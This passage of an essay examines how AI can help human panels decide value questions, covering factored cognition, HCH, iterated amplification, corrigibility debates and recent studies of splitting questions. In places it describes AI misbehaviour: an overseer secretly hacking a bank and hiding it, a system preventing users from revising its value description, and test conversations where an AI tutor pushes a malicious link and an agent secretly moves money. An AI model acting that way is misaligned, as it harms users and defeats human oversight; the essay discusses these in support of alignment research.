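This gives people a larger role than reporting what they already value. If two release plans are on a par, the panel cannot choose wrongly between them, but its choice can still settle what the panel stands for. In a 2026 Cherwell interview, *Ruth Chang*, she described recognising hard cases as necessary for alignment. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project led by Chang to build simple versions of such a system. One application is recruitment, where the system would flag a hard choice between candidates and prompt the hiring committee to clarify what matters most. The committee's answer would also affect how the system handles later cases.

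Wang argues that AI agents as now designed cannot tell which choices are hard. Many decision-making systems combine several aims into one score, which only allows one option to rank higher than another or tie with it. Others produce a Pareto frontier, a list of options that can't be improved on in one respect without losing something in another. The options in a hard choice appear on this list, but so can the options in an easy one. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are on the frontier because preventing the Holocaust doesn't provide cake.

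A system could ask people about every choice on the frontier. In one study that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, ruled out those that others beat on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Asking works for a policy that people set once, but an agent that makes thousands of decisions would ask far too often. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the alternatives to asking are hidden weights or arbitrary tie-breaking.

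Wang suggests that a system could solve this by using several sets of weights that people could reasonably hold. If the same option scores highest under every set, the system chooses it. If the highest-scoring option depends on the set, the choice is hard. Suppose plan C scores 70 for health and 40 for equal access, while plan D scores 50 and 60. Reasonable people might give health anywhere from 40% to 60% of the weight. Plan C+ is plan C with its health score raised to 72.

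| Weight on health | Plan C | Plan C+ | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.0 | 59.2 | 54.0 |
| 40% | 52.0 | 52.8 | 56.0 |

The two sets of weights rank C and D differently, and improving C slightly does not change that, so the system would ask the panel. But if its designers had chosen a range of 55% to 65%, every set of weights would rank C higher and the system would not ask. Deciding which weights are reasonable is therefore also a value question, and someone has to answer it before the system can find the hard choices. The method also assumes that each set of weights can be added up, so it does not solve the problem of interacting considerations.

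Wang's argument applies less clearly to language models, which can say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang accepts that the argument about systems that optimise several aims may not apply to them directly. Wang still sees a language model as playing the part of a decision-maker, and doubts that developers could train one to label hard choices reliably. But if people will make the decision anyway, the model need not experience any difficulty itself, as long as it predicts well enough which choices people would want to make.

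The data for learning this are poor. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers generally make people choose between two answers and do not let them say that the answers are incomparable, so someone who picks at random looks the same as someone with a clear preference. Flanigan and Si simulated letting people report that they could not decide. This considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn people's preferences accurately, even when the report did not distinguish indifference from inner conflict.

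Chang's proposal treats a hard choice differently from a tie, but Wang doubts that the general public could reliably tell them apart without training. A system could avoid the problem by asking a follow-up question, such as whether a small improvement to one plan would settle the matter. That takes more of people's time but requires no philosophical vocabulary.

Wang also objects that people have long used software that cannot recognise hard choices, and that stopping to ask would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car. Both objections apply only weakly to the ageing panel, which has time to decide and much more at stake. A more serious problem is that the system judges whether the plans are on a par before the panel sees them. If it has left out a decisive fact, an easy choice can look hard, and the panel may commit to a plan that its members would have rejected if they had known it.

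### When the conflict is only between measures

Some apparent tradeoffs come from how people measure what they value. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, examines the common claim that AI developers must give up some accuracy to make a predictive model fair. Developers who consider only models that meet a fairness rule choose from a smaller set, and the best model in that set may be less accurate than the best in the full set, but never more accurate. Fazelpour argues that this mathematical fact does not support many people's conclusion that society must choose between accuracy and fairness.

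The measure of accuracy may be a poor one. A healthcare provider may want to identify patients with severe needs but train a model to predict their medical spending. In a case Fazelpour cites, spending was an especially unreliable guide to the needs of Black patients, partly because of injustice. A fairness rule could make such a model worse at predicting spending but better at identifying need. The provider would then improve both fairness and its ability to identify need, even though the model's measured accuracy fell.

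A model's effect also depends on the people who use it. Doctors may make better decisions with a slightly less accurate model that they understand, because they can tell when to trust it. Effects can also change over time. An update that makes a model more accurate overall can make the decisions people reach with it worse if it introduces errors in cases where they had learned to rely on it. But looking further ahead does not always remove a conflict. A lender that approves more loans to a disadvantaged group may seem fairer at first, but borrowers who cannot repay will end up with worse credit. Fazelpour accepts that real conflicts between values remain and that a closer look often reveals new ones.

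The same thing could happen with the ageing treatment. Suppose the system estimates health benefits from expected savings in medical spending. Poor regions spend little on medicine, so a plan that starts with them appears to do little for health. A panel reading the summary would then have to decide how much health to give up for fairness. Before deciding, the panellists should ask what the health figure measures. If the system counts years of healthy life instead, the plan may do better on both health and fairness, leaving the panel with no tradeoff to decide.

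## Splitting a question into small local judgments

The argument for compression assumes that whoever decides a question has to take in all of it. Factoring avoids this by having many people each answer a small piece and others combine the answers, so nobody takes in the whole question. If this works for value questions, the panel doesn't need a ten-page summary of the release plans. The limit on how much one person can consider together would apply to each piece rather than to the whole ruling.

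### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

Ought, an organisation that studies how machine learning can help people deliberate, explains the idea with a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. They can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but they can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose they can also hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. The copies are just as capable and motivated, have 15 minutes each, and work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification, then asks what would be possible if each copy had 100 copies to help it, and so on.

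With two levels of assistants there are 10,101 people, who together do about 2,500 hours of thinking. The 10,000 at the bottom could read all the forecasts on the ageing treatment if each read four pages. But everyone above them has 15 minutes for up to 100 reports, or nine seconds per report, so the reports must be very short. Factoring therefore still involves compression, but in thousands of small reductions instead of one large one, each answering a question that its reader chose to ask.

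A participant in an online discussion of the idea gave an example that involves values as well as facts. Someone wants to buy a house and would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety, walkability, price and things to do. Given a very long time, the buyer could research every neighbourhood in turn. Alternatively, many copies of the buyer could divide the work. One copy would examine one feature of one neighbourhood, and another would collect the reports on that neighbourhood and judge it as a whole. Other copies would compare neighbourhoods in pairs, eliminating one each time, until one remained.

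Suppose there are 200 cities, each with 30 neighbourhoods, and 20 features to check in each neighbourhood. The bottom level then needs 120,000 copies. The tournament has 6,000 entrants and lasts 13 rounds, and no copy in it compares more than two neighbourhoods at once.

The copies at the bottom mostly collect facts. The copies who judge neighbourhoods do the weighing, and they all care about the same things because they are the same person. But a copy with 20 reports has far more than four things to relate, and walkability may be worth little where the streets are dangerous at night. The buyer also had to list the features beforehand. Someone who spends an afternoon in a neighbourhood may dislike it for a reason that was not on their list, even though 20 copies who each checked one feature all reported favourably. Another participant in the discussion accepted that the example assumes such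 questions can be factored, and said that nobody knew whether it would go well.

### A person who can consult themselves

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised version with no bottom level. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, without end. Christiano calls this HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". As a formula,

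HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to question Q when he can put other questions to HCH

HCH is an endless tree of people, so nobody could build it. Christiano offered it as the most precise definition then available of a person's enlightened judgment, and said that it had plenty of problems.

HCH could fill a gap in the formula for what a summary loses. The formula assumes a value v for each option, but no panellist has worked these values out. HCH would define v as whatever the panellist would conclude with help from unlimited copies of themselves. But this is the right v only if splitting the question preserves the panellist's values. Christiano said it was unclear whether the versions developers could build would still reflect the person's judgment. A more guarded person would be more likely to get answers that reflect their interests, but the system would be less capable.

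### Training a model to imitate the tree

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose a way to approximate such a tree, which they call iterated amplification. It trains a model with the help of a human expert, and four processes run side by side:

1. The expert takes a question, asks the model a series of subquestions, and uses its replies to answer the original question.
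2. A second model learns to predict what the expert does, including which subquestions they ask and how they combine the replies.
3. The second model stands in for the expert and, together with the first model, answers many more questions.
4. The first model trains on these questions and answers, so it learns to give directly an answer that previously took several steps.

At the start, the model replies at random, and the expert can answer only simple questions. The model learns to copy those answers. The expert can then use the model's answers to tackle slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer in turn. If all goes well, the model comes to approximate a very large team of copies of the expert.

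The expert does not have to read everything a question depends on. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The expert may be able to split this question after looking at small parts of the document, and keep splitting the pieces until each depends on one isolated fact.

The researchers' main example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. The expert could ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what might go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits into questions about particular routes and groups of users. The question about cost raises another about how the city should weigh immediate costs against distant ones, which depends partly on how much people care about the future for its own sake. The expert also uses values whenever they combine answers, for example in deciding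 which risks are acceptable. Nobody writes these values down. The researchers hope the model will learn them from how the expert combines answers, while it learns to do the task well.

The splitting need not be efficient, because each round of training only requires that the expert and several copies of the model do better together than one copy alone. The researchers tested the training on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, and used a short program instead of a person to split the questions. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, and the program needed to supply only 6,000 to 24,000 decisions per task. The tasks had exact answers and involved no values, and the researchers say the results do not indicate whether people can split real problems.

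After training, the model answers by itself. It may not split the question, and it may reach its answer by a method no expert used. If it ruled on the release plans, people's judgments would have shaped the ruling through training, but no person would have made it. The ruling might be a very good forecast of what the panel would decide after long thought, but anyone who thinks such decisions get their authority from people's own deliberation would still want the panel to decide.

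### What makes a good piece

Not every way of dividing up work makes it easier. Rafael Harth, who has written a series of essays on factored cognition, argues that solving a subproblem differs from just thinking about a problem for an hour because the solution is short, counting only the part that matters for the whole problem. After an hour with a chess position, a player has many half-formed ideas that no short message could pass on. If the player instead works out whether one particular bishop move is any good, the result may be that it is terrible. The person choosing the move needs only that verdict, however long or complex the analysis behind it was.

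Harth compares this to three teams writing a program of 900,000 lines. If the program divides well, each team needs just a short description of what goes into the others' parts and what comes out. Each team's job is then only slightly harder than writing a separate program of 300,000 lines. If the program divides badly, every team has to keep track of what the others are doing.

Many factual parts of the ageing question can be handed off and answered separately. Estimating how many people over eighty would die before their turn could take months, but whoever is working on the larger question needs only a number and a range. The person judging whether the oldest-first plan is fair can also give a short answer if a reply like "70 out of 100" is allowed. But fairness may depend on facts that other people are still working out, such as how fast production will grow. If there are five such facts,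 each with two possible outcomes, a complete answer must contain 32 verdicts, one for each combination.

The person above could wait for the facts and include them in the question. Iterated amplification allows this, because one copy can start after another has finished. This makes the answer short again but lengthens the question. When the weight of a consideration depends on its context, whoever weighs it needs that context, which limits how small each piece of the question can be.

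Harth also told a reader that splitting can add a lot of work, because people often don't know how to divide a topic well until they have thought about it at length. That may be difficult for the person at the top of Ought's tree, who has 15 minutes.

### How small the pieces must be

Christiano also wants small pieces for safety. Some questions would lead even a careful person to answer badly, for example because they contain a clever argument for doing harm. Asking ten copies of the person would not help, since the same argument would convince all of them. A small enough piece is too short to contain such an argument.

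The hope depends on a condition. Suppose that people can split any complex question into simpler ones until they reach pieces of complexity k₀, which they can't split any further. Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest question that would lead a person badly astray. The method needs

k₀ < kₐ

so that the smallest pieces are all simple enough for people to answer safely. Christiano suggested measuring complexity by how unlikely a person would be to think of the question if they were picking questions at random, but expected that someone would find a better definition.

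By this measure, a piece is simpler than the original question if it could have come from many different questions. "When did this happen?" might be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. If a question has 16 pieces, a piece is guaranteed to be simpler if nobody who sees it has more than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. This is not strictly required, since pieces can be simpler for other reasons.

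For value questions, keeping this guarantee can mean removing details that affect the answer. "How many people live past eighty?" can be answered without knowing the question behind it, whereas "Is it worse for a man of 75 to die waiting for the ageing treatment than for a woman of 30 to start it ten years late?" reveals almost all of the question behind it. An organiser could hide its origin by asking whether old people have a stronger claim than young people. But a panellist might say no to that in general and still think that the man should go first, because he will die if he waits.

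Christiano guessed that it would be safe to rely on a person who might receive any of about 10⁸ different inputs, because testers could search that many for harmful ones, but that it would not be safe with 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ inputs cover every two-word phrase, and 10³⁰ cover phrases of about seven words. Ordinary English is more predictable than arbitrary strings of words, so the same numbers of inputs cover normal text of roughly 10 and 38 words.

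Low-bandwidth oversight limits how much the overseer reads at once. The overseer can pass larger items to someone else without opening them. For example, they might see only the question "Does this plan harm this group?" and send the plan itself to another person to examine. Under high-bandwidth oversight, the overseer may spend between 15 minutes and a day on one input, reading as much of it as they can.

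The safety argument is about the low-bandwidth version, although many readers of Christiano's early posts pictured thoughtful people working for a day at a time. Because the low-bandwidth version limits the inputs, developers could in principle record the person's reply to every possible input and use the list in place of the person. The tree couldn't decide anything that the list couldn't. A panellist's values would affect the ruling only to the extent that their replies to very short questions reflect them.

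High-bandwidth oversight keeps more of the panellist's judgment, but it lacks the main protection against misleading inputs. A person who compares whole release plans in a day still needs a summary of the forecasts.

### Knowledge that only whole questions reach

Wei Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that splitting a task into small pieces loses knowledge that people can't put into words. A skilled translator, for example, has learned from a great many sentences but cannot inspect or describe much of what they learned. They can use it only by reading a sentence in context and seeing what translation comes to mind. If one person gets the first half of the sentence and another gets the second half, neither can use that knowledge fully.

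Wei Dai suspects that acting helpfully on someone's behalf depends on the same sort of knowledge. An overseer who splits up a request must first understand what the person means by it and form a picture of the person, using everything the overseer knows about people in general. The overseer must then find a course of action that balances the request as worded against the person's morals and values and leaves the person in control. People can do this without being able to explain how, provided they see the whole request and know something about who is asking.

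If a tree also splits this work, no overseer sees enough to use that knowledge. Wei Dai concludes that the overseer then takes language too literally and has no independent judgment of what the person wants or needs, or of how to balance the two. If asked to make money, such a system might secretly hack into a bank because it never worked out that the person would think this wrong.

A literal overseer may not notice that anything is missing, because recognizing that a sentence is ambiguous takes a good command of the language. Wei Dai asked Christiano about a sentence beginning "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". It could mean that some of the undisciplined children were restless and others were not, or that the undisciplined children in general tended to be restless. Christiano explained how copies could list possible meanings for each part of the sentence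 and combine them. But finding the second reading would take a much deeper tree, and perhaps a search through a very large database of how people use such phrases.

A panellist's sense of fairness could work in the same way. Someone who reads the whole lottery plan might feel that it humiliates old people, who would have to watch younger winners recover while they themselves decline. If three copies are instead asked whether lotteries are fair, how long old people can wait and whether envy is a serious harm, all three could answer sensibly without having that reaction.

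In *Intuition*, Harth raises the related worry that nearly all thinking consists of steps nobody can observe. Harth thinks "intuition" is just the word people use when they can't explain a result afterwards, though they often treat it as a special way of thinking. Most adults, for example, know that 8 × 5 is 40 without noticing how they got there. Harth calls such steps primitives, because the person who takes them can't divide them any further. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had very powerful primitives. The AI researcher Rohin Shah tells a story in which Ramanujan solved hard problems by asking himself what the answer should be, and the answer came.

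A tree must therefore either use the primitives its members already have or help them develop new ones. New primitives mostly come from talent and long experience with many similar problems, which nobody can acquire in 15 minutes. Harth thinks organisers could start with an expert, but that the expert could not develop many new primitives inside the tree.

This is a particular problem for new value questions. A doctor who has spent decades deciding which patients to treat first has a trained sense of such cases, and a tree of copies could draw on it. But nobody has a trained sense of what is fair in a world where some people age at half speed. One person might develop it by thinking about the question for years. Copies who each start afresh and stop after fifteen minutes would have to write down whatever they noticed, and they may be unable to put the most important reactions into words.

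### Christiano's replies

Christiano accepts the translation example but proposes to keep splitting tasks anyway. The overseer can then respond only to a limited set of common questions. Translations get worse, and eventually the overseer may know no French and can only recommend a dictionary. Christiano cares most about whether enough of these limited overseers together could still work out anything, given the right information.

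That loss may be acceptable in translation, where the customer wants a good French sentence and doesn't care whose knowledge produced it. But in deferral, it matters whose values produce the ruling. An overseer who has lost part of the panellist's sense of fairness may still reason well, but about a poorer set of values than the panellist's.

The second reply is that the tree can recover lost knowledge from outside sources. Overseers who know no French could use dictionaries, translated texts or human translators. Wei Dai sees two problems with this. If the overseers can only follow literal instructions, it's unclear why anyone should use them instead of training a model directly on those sources. Learning from outside experts also brings back the earlier dilemma, since large questions might mislead the experts and small ones would miss much of what they know.

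Christiano adds, in a separate exchange, that people can spread any knowledge they can formalize across many workers, so intuition only saves time. This is persuasive for calculus, but people defer value questions largely because nobody has managed to formalize the answers. The only complete outside source on a panellist's values is the panellist. Records of past choices would help with familiar matters, but for the ageing treatment, someone would have to show the panellist whole plans and ask. That is ordinary deferral, and the panellist would still need a summary.

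Small pieces could at least record values that depend on context. In Christiano's sketch, one entry might state that in a certain kind of situation the person cares mostly about one thing, unless the choice would affect certain others. Each phrase in that entry would lead to a large tree of further entries. Such a tree could record the conditions that a panellist attaches to the sale. But someone has to discover each condition first, and the panellist may notice it only when a full plan violates it.

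The third reply is that the system only has to try to do what people want and not stop them from correcting it. Christiano does not promise that it will never misjudge what they value. On this view, the bank example would be a failure of competence, which a capable system would probably avoid and from which people could recover. It would be much worse if the system hid the theft because it expected people to object. Part of the disagreement was about words. Wei Dai later added a note that the post uses "corrigibility", the term for this openness to correction, somewhat differently from Christiano. Christiano called the post a reasonable objection but not a decisive one.

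Even this lower target restricts how people may split a value question. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano warns against asking first what the user values and then what behaviour is best by those values. Whoever answers the second question may treat a rough description of the values as final, and the best plan by that description could include preventing the user from revising it. Christiano would instead ask what to do given that the description is a best guess at what this user values. Calling it a best guess gives the next overseer a reason to check with the user, but someone who wanted shorter pieces could easily cut that qualification.

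Aiming for correctable errors is a good answer when people can see an error and undo it. A panel could reverse a bad rule about who joins the waiting list next year, but it could not help those who had already died waiting. And when a panel rejects a result, someone has to find which of thousands of local judgments was wrong. Wei Dai raised this problem for translation. A programmer looking for a mistake can check each intermediate result against their own feel for the language, but overseers who see only fragments have lost that feel. Christiano's answer was to add the failure to the system's store of experience and trust whatever mechanism makes decisions from it. That could prevent similar mistakes later, but it doesn't help with a ruling that people make only once.

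### The comparison with human organisations

Companies and governments already split large problems among people who each see only a part. In a 2022 essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that their record is a good reason to expect factoring to fail. Wentworth presented the essay as a deliberately one-sided rant meant to convey intuitions, not a considered view. In it, Wentworth calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and argues that real bureaucracies work badly even though most people in them are decent and try to help. The essay attributes this to the difficulty of coordination and the scarcity of good ways to divide work.

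Wentworth gives an example that closely resembles deferral, in which a business owner knows what they want from a contract but little about the law, while their lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. Product designers and engineers have the same difficulty. Many people would benefit from a general solution, but Wentworth thinks nobody has found one.

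If Wentworth is right, values and expertise are hard to split between two parties, and a panel that supplies only values and leaves everything else to an AI system is in the owner's position. But the example doesn't show that the owner's contract is bad. Most people who sign a contract drafted by a lawyer get roughly what they wanted. The panel might also tolerate a small loss of this kind.

Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH for other reasons, replied that Wentworth had applied intuitions about human institutions to a very different setting. Economic theories of why firms and markets are inefficient assume that people have different interests. Most of the inefficiencies in those theories would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing, as copies of one person do. An idealised tree also has unlimited labour, so it can do as much coordination as it needs. Christiano and colleagues had made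 a similar point in 2018, writing that copies of a model involve no office politics or conflicting preferences.

Wentworth answered that shared goals do not solve the problem of information. At start-ups of about 20 people, where nearly everyone seemed to share the same goals, Wentworth had still seen plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic, whose members spent hours each week negotiating what each could do. They trusted each other completely, but negotiating was a burden until they put a price on risk and let each person decide whether an outing was worth it. Wei Dai agreed that it takes work to find out how much something burdens another person. But a tree with free labour could do a lot of that work, and Wei Dai thought Wentworth had not explained why shared goals and unlimited help would not be enough.

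Wentworth's other answer is that a message can reach the top of the tree by being persuasive, whether or not it is true. A copy far down the tree might ignore its task and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive enough, each copy above passes it on. In a very large tree, copies will produce many such messages, and the most persuasive will rise furthest even if everyone means well. In the ageing case, a vivid story about one patient could reach the top more easily than a dull table about a million.

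A commenter on Harth's work makes a similar complaint about the lack of conversation. In a good meeting, someone silent for an hour may speak up when another person proposes something they know won't work. Under factored cognition, each person in effect delivers a report and leaves before the others speak. A panellist who would object to the sale if they heard about the people who have to stop the treatment never hears about them. The person above could call in a new copy and ask, but only if they suspect there is an objection.

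Wei Dai's point about shared interests also applies less well outside the thought experiment. Nobody can copy a panellist, so organisers would have to give the pieces to different people, or to models that learned from different people. One person might judge how bad it is to lose the treatment and another how bad it is to wait for it. If their values differ, the combined ruling may match neither person's view. Organisers could instead train a separate tree of models to imitate each of the 12 panellists, but the panel would then have up to 12 different rulings to reconcile.

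Even perfect copies might come to prefer different things. Slovic's research suggests that people partly construct their preferences as they answer, so what a copy reads could change what it prefers. One copy might spend its 15 minutes reading about people who lost the treatment and aged fast, while another reads about people who died waiting for it. They could reach opposite views of the sale and report them to a copy who had read neither account.

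## Whether small judgments add up to a sound ruling

When several people answer the parts of a question, combining their reasonable answers can produce a ruling that most of them oppose. Suppose three panellists agree that governments should release the ageing treatment only if its benefit is large enough and access is fair enough. The organisers ask them about each condition separately.

| Panellist | Benefit large enough? | Access fair enough? | Release? |
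|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Both conditions pass, so a system that combined the answers would release the treatment. Yet two of the three panellists oppose release, and both reasoned correctly from the rule they all share. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Splitting the question into more conditions can make the problem worse. If 12 panellists consider 12 conditions and each rejects a different one, every condition passes by 11 to 1 while all 12 panellists oppose release.

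In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting method always avoids such contradictions if it accepts any consistent views the panellists hold, gives each of them equal influence and treats every question by the same rule. Organisers therefore have to give something up. They could hold a single vote on release and ignore the votes on the conditions, but then each panellist would have to take in the whole question, which factoring was meant to avoid.

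Voting on each condition separately has an advantage when the conditions are factual. Suppose both conditions hold, and each panellist judges each one correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. Separate votes then approve release 61% of the time. A direct vote approves it only 48.5% of the time, because a panellist who is wrong about either condition votes against release. But if only one condition holds, separate votes wrongly approve release 17% of the time, compared with 11% for a direct vote.

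In these figures, disagreement counts as error. On a value question, the second panellist's "no" on access may express what that person cares about, in which case other people's votes cannot correct it. A tree made of copies of one panellist avoids this conflict only as long as the copies judge alike.

### How errors accumulate

Local judgments can go wrong even when everyone shares the same values, in the sense that a person would have answered differently with the whole question in view. Suppose a ruling depends on nine steps, each right 95% of the time, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all nine steps are right is

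0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

Each step would have to be right about 99.4% of the time to raise this to 95%. If each of the 10,101 people in Ought's two-level thought experiment were right 99.99% of the time, the chance that nobody had made a mistake would still be only 36%.

Real trees would be less fragile, because someone higher up may notice a strange answer and ask again, and many mistakes don't change the ruling. Fragility also depends a lot on the rule that combines the answers. If nine people with the same 95% reliability all answered one question and the majority decided, five of them would have to be wrong to make the majority wrong, which would happen about once in 30,000 cases.

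The ageing question probably contains both kinds of dependence. A forecast of production may rest on dozens of estimates whose errors roughly cancel out, but a single wrong answer about what happens to people who stop the treatment could reverse the ruling.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2020 Ought tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge the whole argument. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported each of those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the claim counted as true only if all its steps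 passed.

The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true (precision 0.91), but it missed the other 14 true claims (recall 0.42). It classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly (accuracy 0.69).

Ought chose the settings behind these figures after seeing the data. The settings determined how to combine the judges' estimates for a step and how high the result had to be for the step to pass. The best settings relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step. With more ordinary settings, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so small changes in the settings had large effects.

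Some of the mistakes occurred because no short quotation could convey the relevant meaning. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers or immature adults. Several remarks across the review made clear that they were adults, one of them a college graduate, but the second expert could not find a short passage that proved it. The same problem affected true claims. One reviewer's admiration for a film came through in a whole paragraph about its heroine's misfortunes, but no single sentence in it conveyed much about the film's quality.

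These reviews were about a page long, short enough to read in a few minutes. The judges had trouble because they saw only fragments, not because the text was too long. Ought expected larger trees to help, and trees with two levels scored slightly better than those with one, but the experiment was too small to show that the difference was real.

A release plan's unfairness could be similarly spread across several rules. Suppose clinics open only during office hours, the application form asks for a fixed address, and patients must travel to a city for the second dose. A judge who saw only one of these rules might reasonably approve it, even though together they would keep out many poor people. An objector who could quote only one rule at a time would struggle to show their combined effect.

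In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues applied the same general idea to summarising whole books, building each summary piece by piece using human feedback. Researchers who later reviewed this work counted it as an early success for splitting up a realistic task. But a summary of a novel can still be useful if it misses a theme, while a ruling may depend on the one detail that was left out. Liu's agents, which passed notes down a chain, lost the most when each note summarised an earlier one.

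### Which questions survive splitting

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent experiments that compare splitting across several kinds of task. The experiments used questions on which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. People answered the rest, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. The table compares the results with those of the model alone and of people who answered the whole question without help. The figures for people are majority votes.

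| Task | Questions | People unaided | With splitting | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding long stories | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Facts that need several searches | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| Hard science | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 52.9% | 0% | 82.4% |

The gain of 25 points on long stories is weak evidence about human judgment, because the model answered almost all the pieces itself and splitting only brought people up to the model's score. The factual questions are better evidence for splitting. People answered nearly half of those pieces, and the combined result beat both the people and the model working alone. A typical question asked for a person who met several conditions, each of which someone could look up separately.

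Splitting the science questions into pieces lowered accuracy by 41.7 percentage points, to one right answer out of 12. Most of these questions required an answer that satisfied several technical constraints at once. In some cases the model answered every piece with at least 90% confidence and no questions went to people, yet the conclusion was wrong and the final step had no way to detect the mistake.

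The deception questions, which asked whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, failed for a different reason. In one conversation, an AI tutor talking about gardening tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the question into ten smaller ones about such things as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people answering had no chance to say that it was. In another conversation, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks.

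The groups of questions are small and the participants were not experts. GPT-5-mini is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a better system might split the questions more sensibly. The failure on deception still matters for value questions. A system could split "Is this plan fair?" into questions about delivery dates, prices and the number of clinics, and people could answer all of them correctly without anyone considering fairness.

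One remedy is to keep the main question in view. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had the model state the overall aim and explain how each piece related to it. They collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 questions, each answered both with and without help. The complete failure on deception did not recur. On 371 questions about whether an AI's message was deceptive, people's majority answers were right 48.0% of the time with splitting and 46.9% without it, neither better than guessing.

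Splitting questions into pieces raised overall accuracy slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but the improvement came from questions the model could already answer. On questions the model alone got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The model had filled in many of the pieces in advance, and people mostly reviewed its suggestions. The researchers did not assign people to the methods at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

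In one case, people had to choose the better of two replies to a user who worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. The first reply took up the specific worry and ended with a question, while the second began with general reassurance. All three people who worked unaided chose the first, as had the participant whose preference served as the right answer. Three others received the question in pieces. One piece was which reply gave more empathetic and detailed validation, and the model filled in the second reply as the answer. It then suggested the second reply as better overall, and all three chose it.

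Shi and colleagues note that raters could not see the earlier conversation, so a different preference is not necessarily a mistake. But the pieces introduced a standard, validation, that the first three people may not have used. Similarly, someone who splits fairness into "How long will people wait?" and "How many will die waiting?" has already decided much of what fairness means. A panellist who thinks a lottery treats people as equals cannot express that view by answering either question.

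### Errors that people and systems share

The calculation with nine steps assumed that mistakes were independent. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this assumption is often false. They consider AI agents that do safety research, where someone must combine many results into one estimate of whether the next AI system is safe. The agents may share training data, the human reviewers may share biases, and the studies may share methods and assumptions. Ten papers can each support the claim that a system is safe while relying on the same theory of how AI systems behave, so if that theory is wrong, all ten are unreliable.

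The effect on a combined estimate can be large. Suppose that before any research, the panel thinks there is a 50% chance that the ageing treatment causes serious harm after 20 years. Ten reports then come out in its favour, and each would halve the odds of harm if it were independent of the others. Together they would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that all ten rely on a false assumption and so tell the panel nothing. The chance of harm is then

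0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or about fifty times as high. Every report could be an honest and competent account of what its authors found.

Shared errors can make a sound ruling more likely. If the nine steps in the earlier calculation always failed together, the chance that all were right would be 95% instead of 63%. Organisers therefore need to know how the answers are related as well as how reliable each one is. People who see only one answer cannot tell them how the answers are related.

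Comparing the answers two at a time may not reveal how they are related either. Two fair coin tosses give three facts: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help anyone guess another, but any two together determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of research papers can depend on each other in this way. Choosing a few important papers would make the pattern simpler, but people would then have to trust whoever chose them, much as the panel has to trust the author of its ten pages.

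The wording of questions can introduce the same error into many small value judgments. If every question about the lottery describes people who die waiting, and none describes people the lottery saves, a thousand answers may lean the same way. Adding more judges would make the result look more certain without making it reflect their values any better.

According to the same paper, some pieces remain matters of judgment however finely people split the question. Its example is how relevant an experiment on one specially built model is to the safety of another system. Experts may disagree about this, but current methods assume that one person can answer each piece clearly and correctly. Splitting is still worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in safety research.

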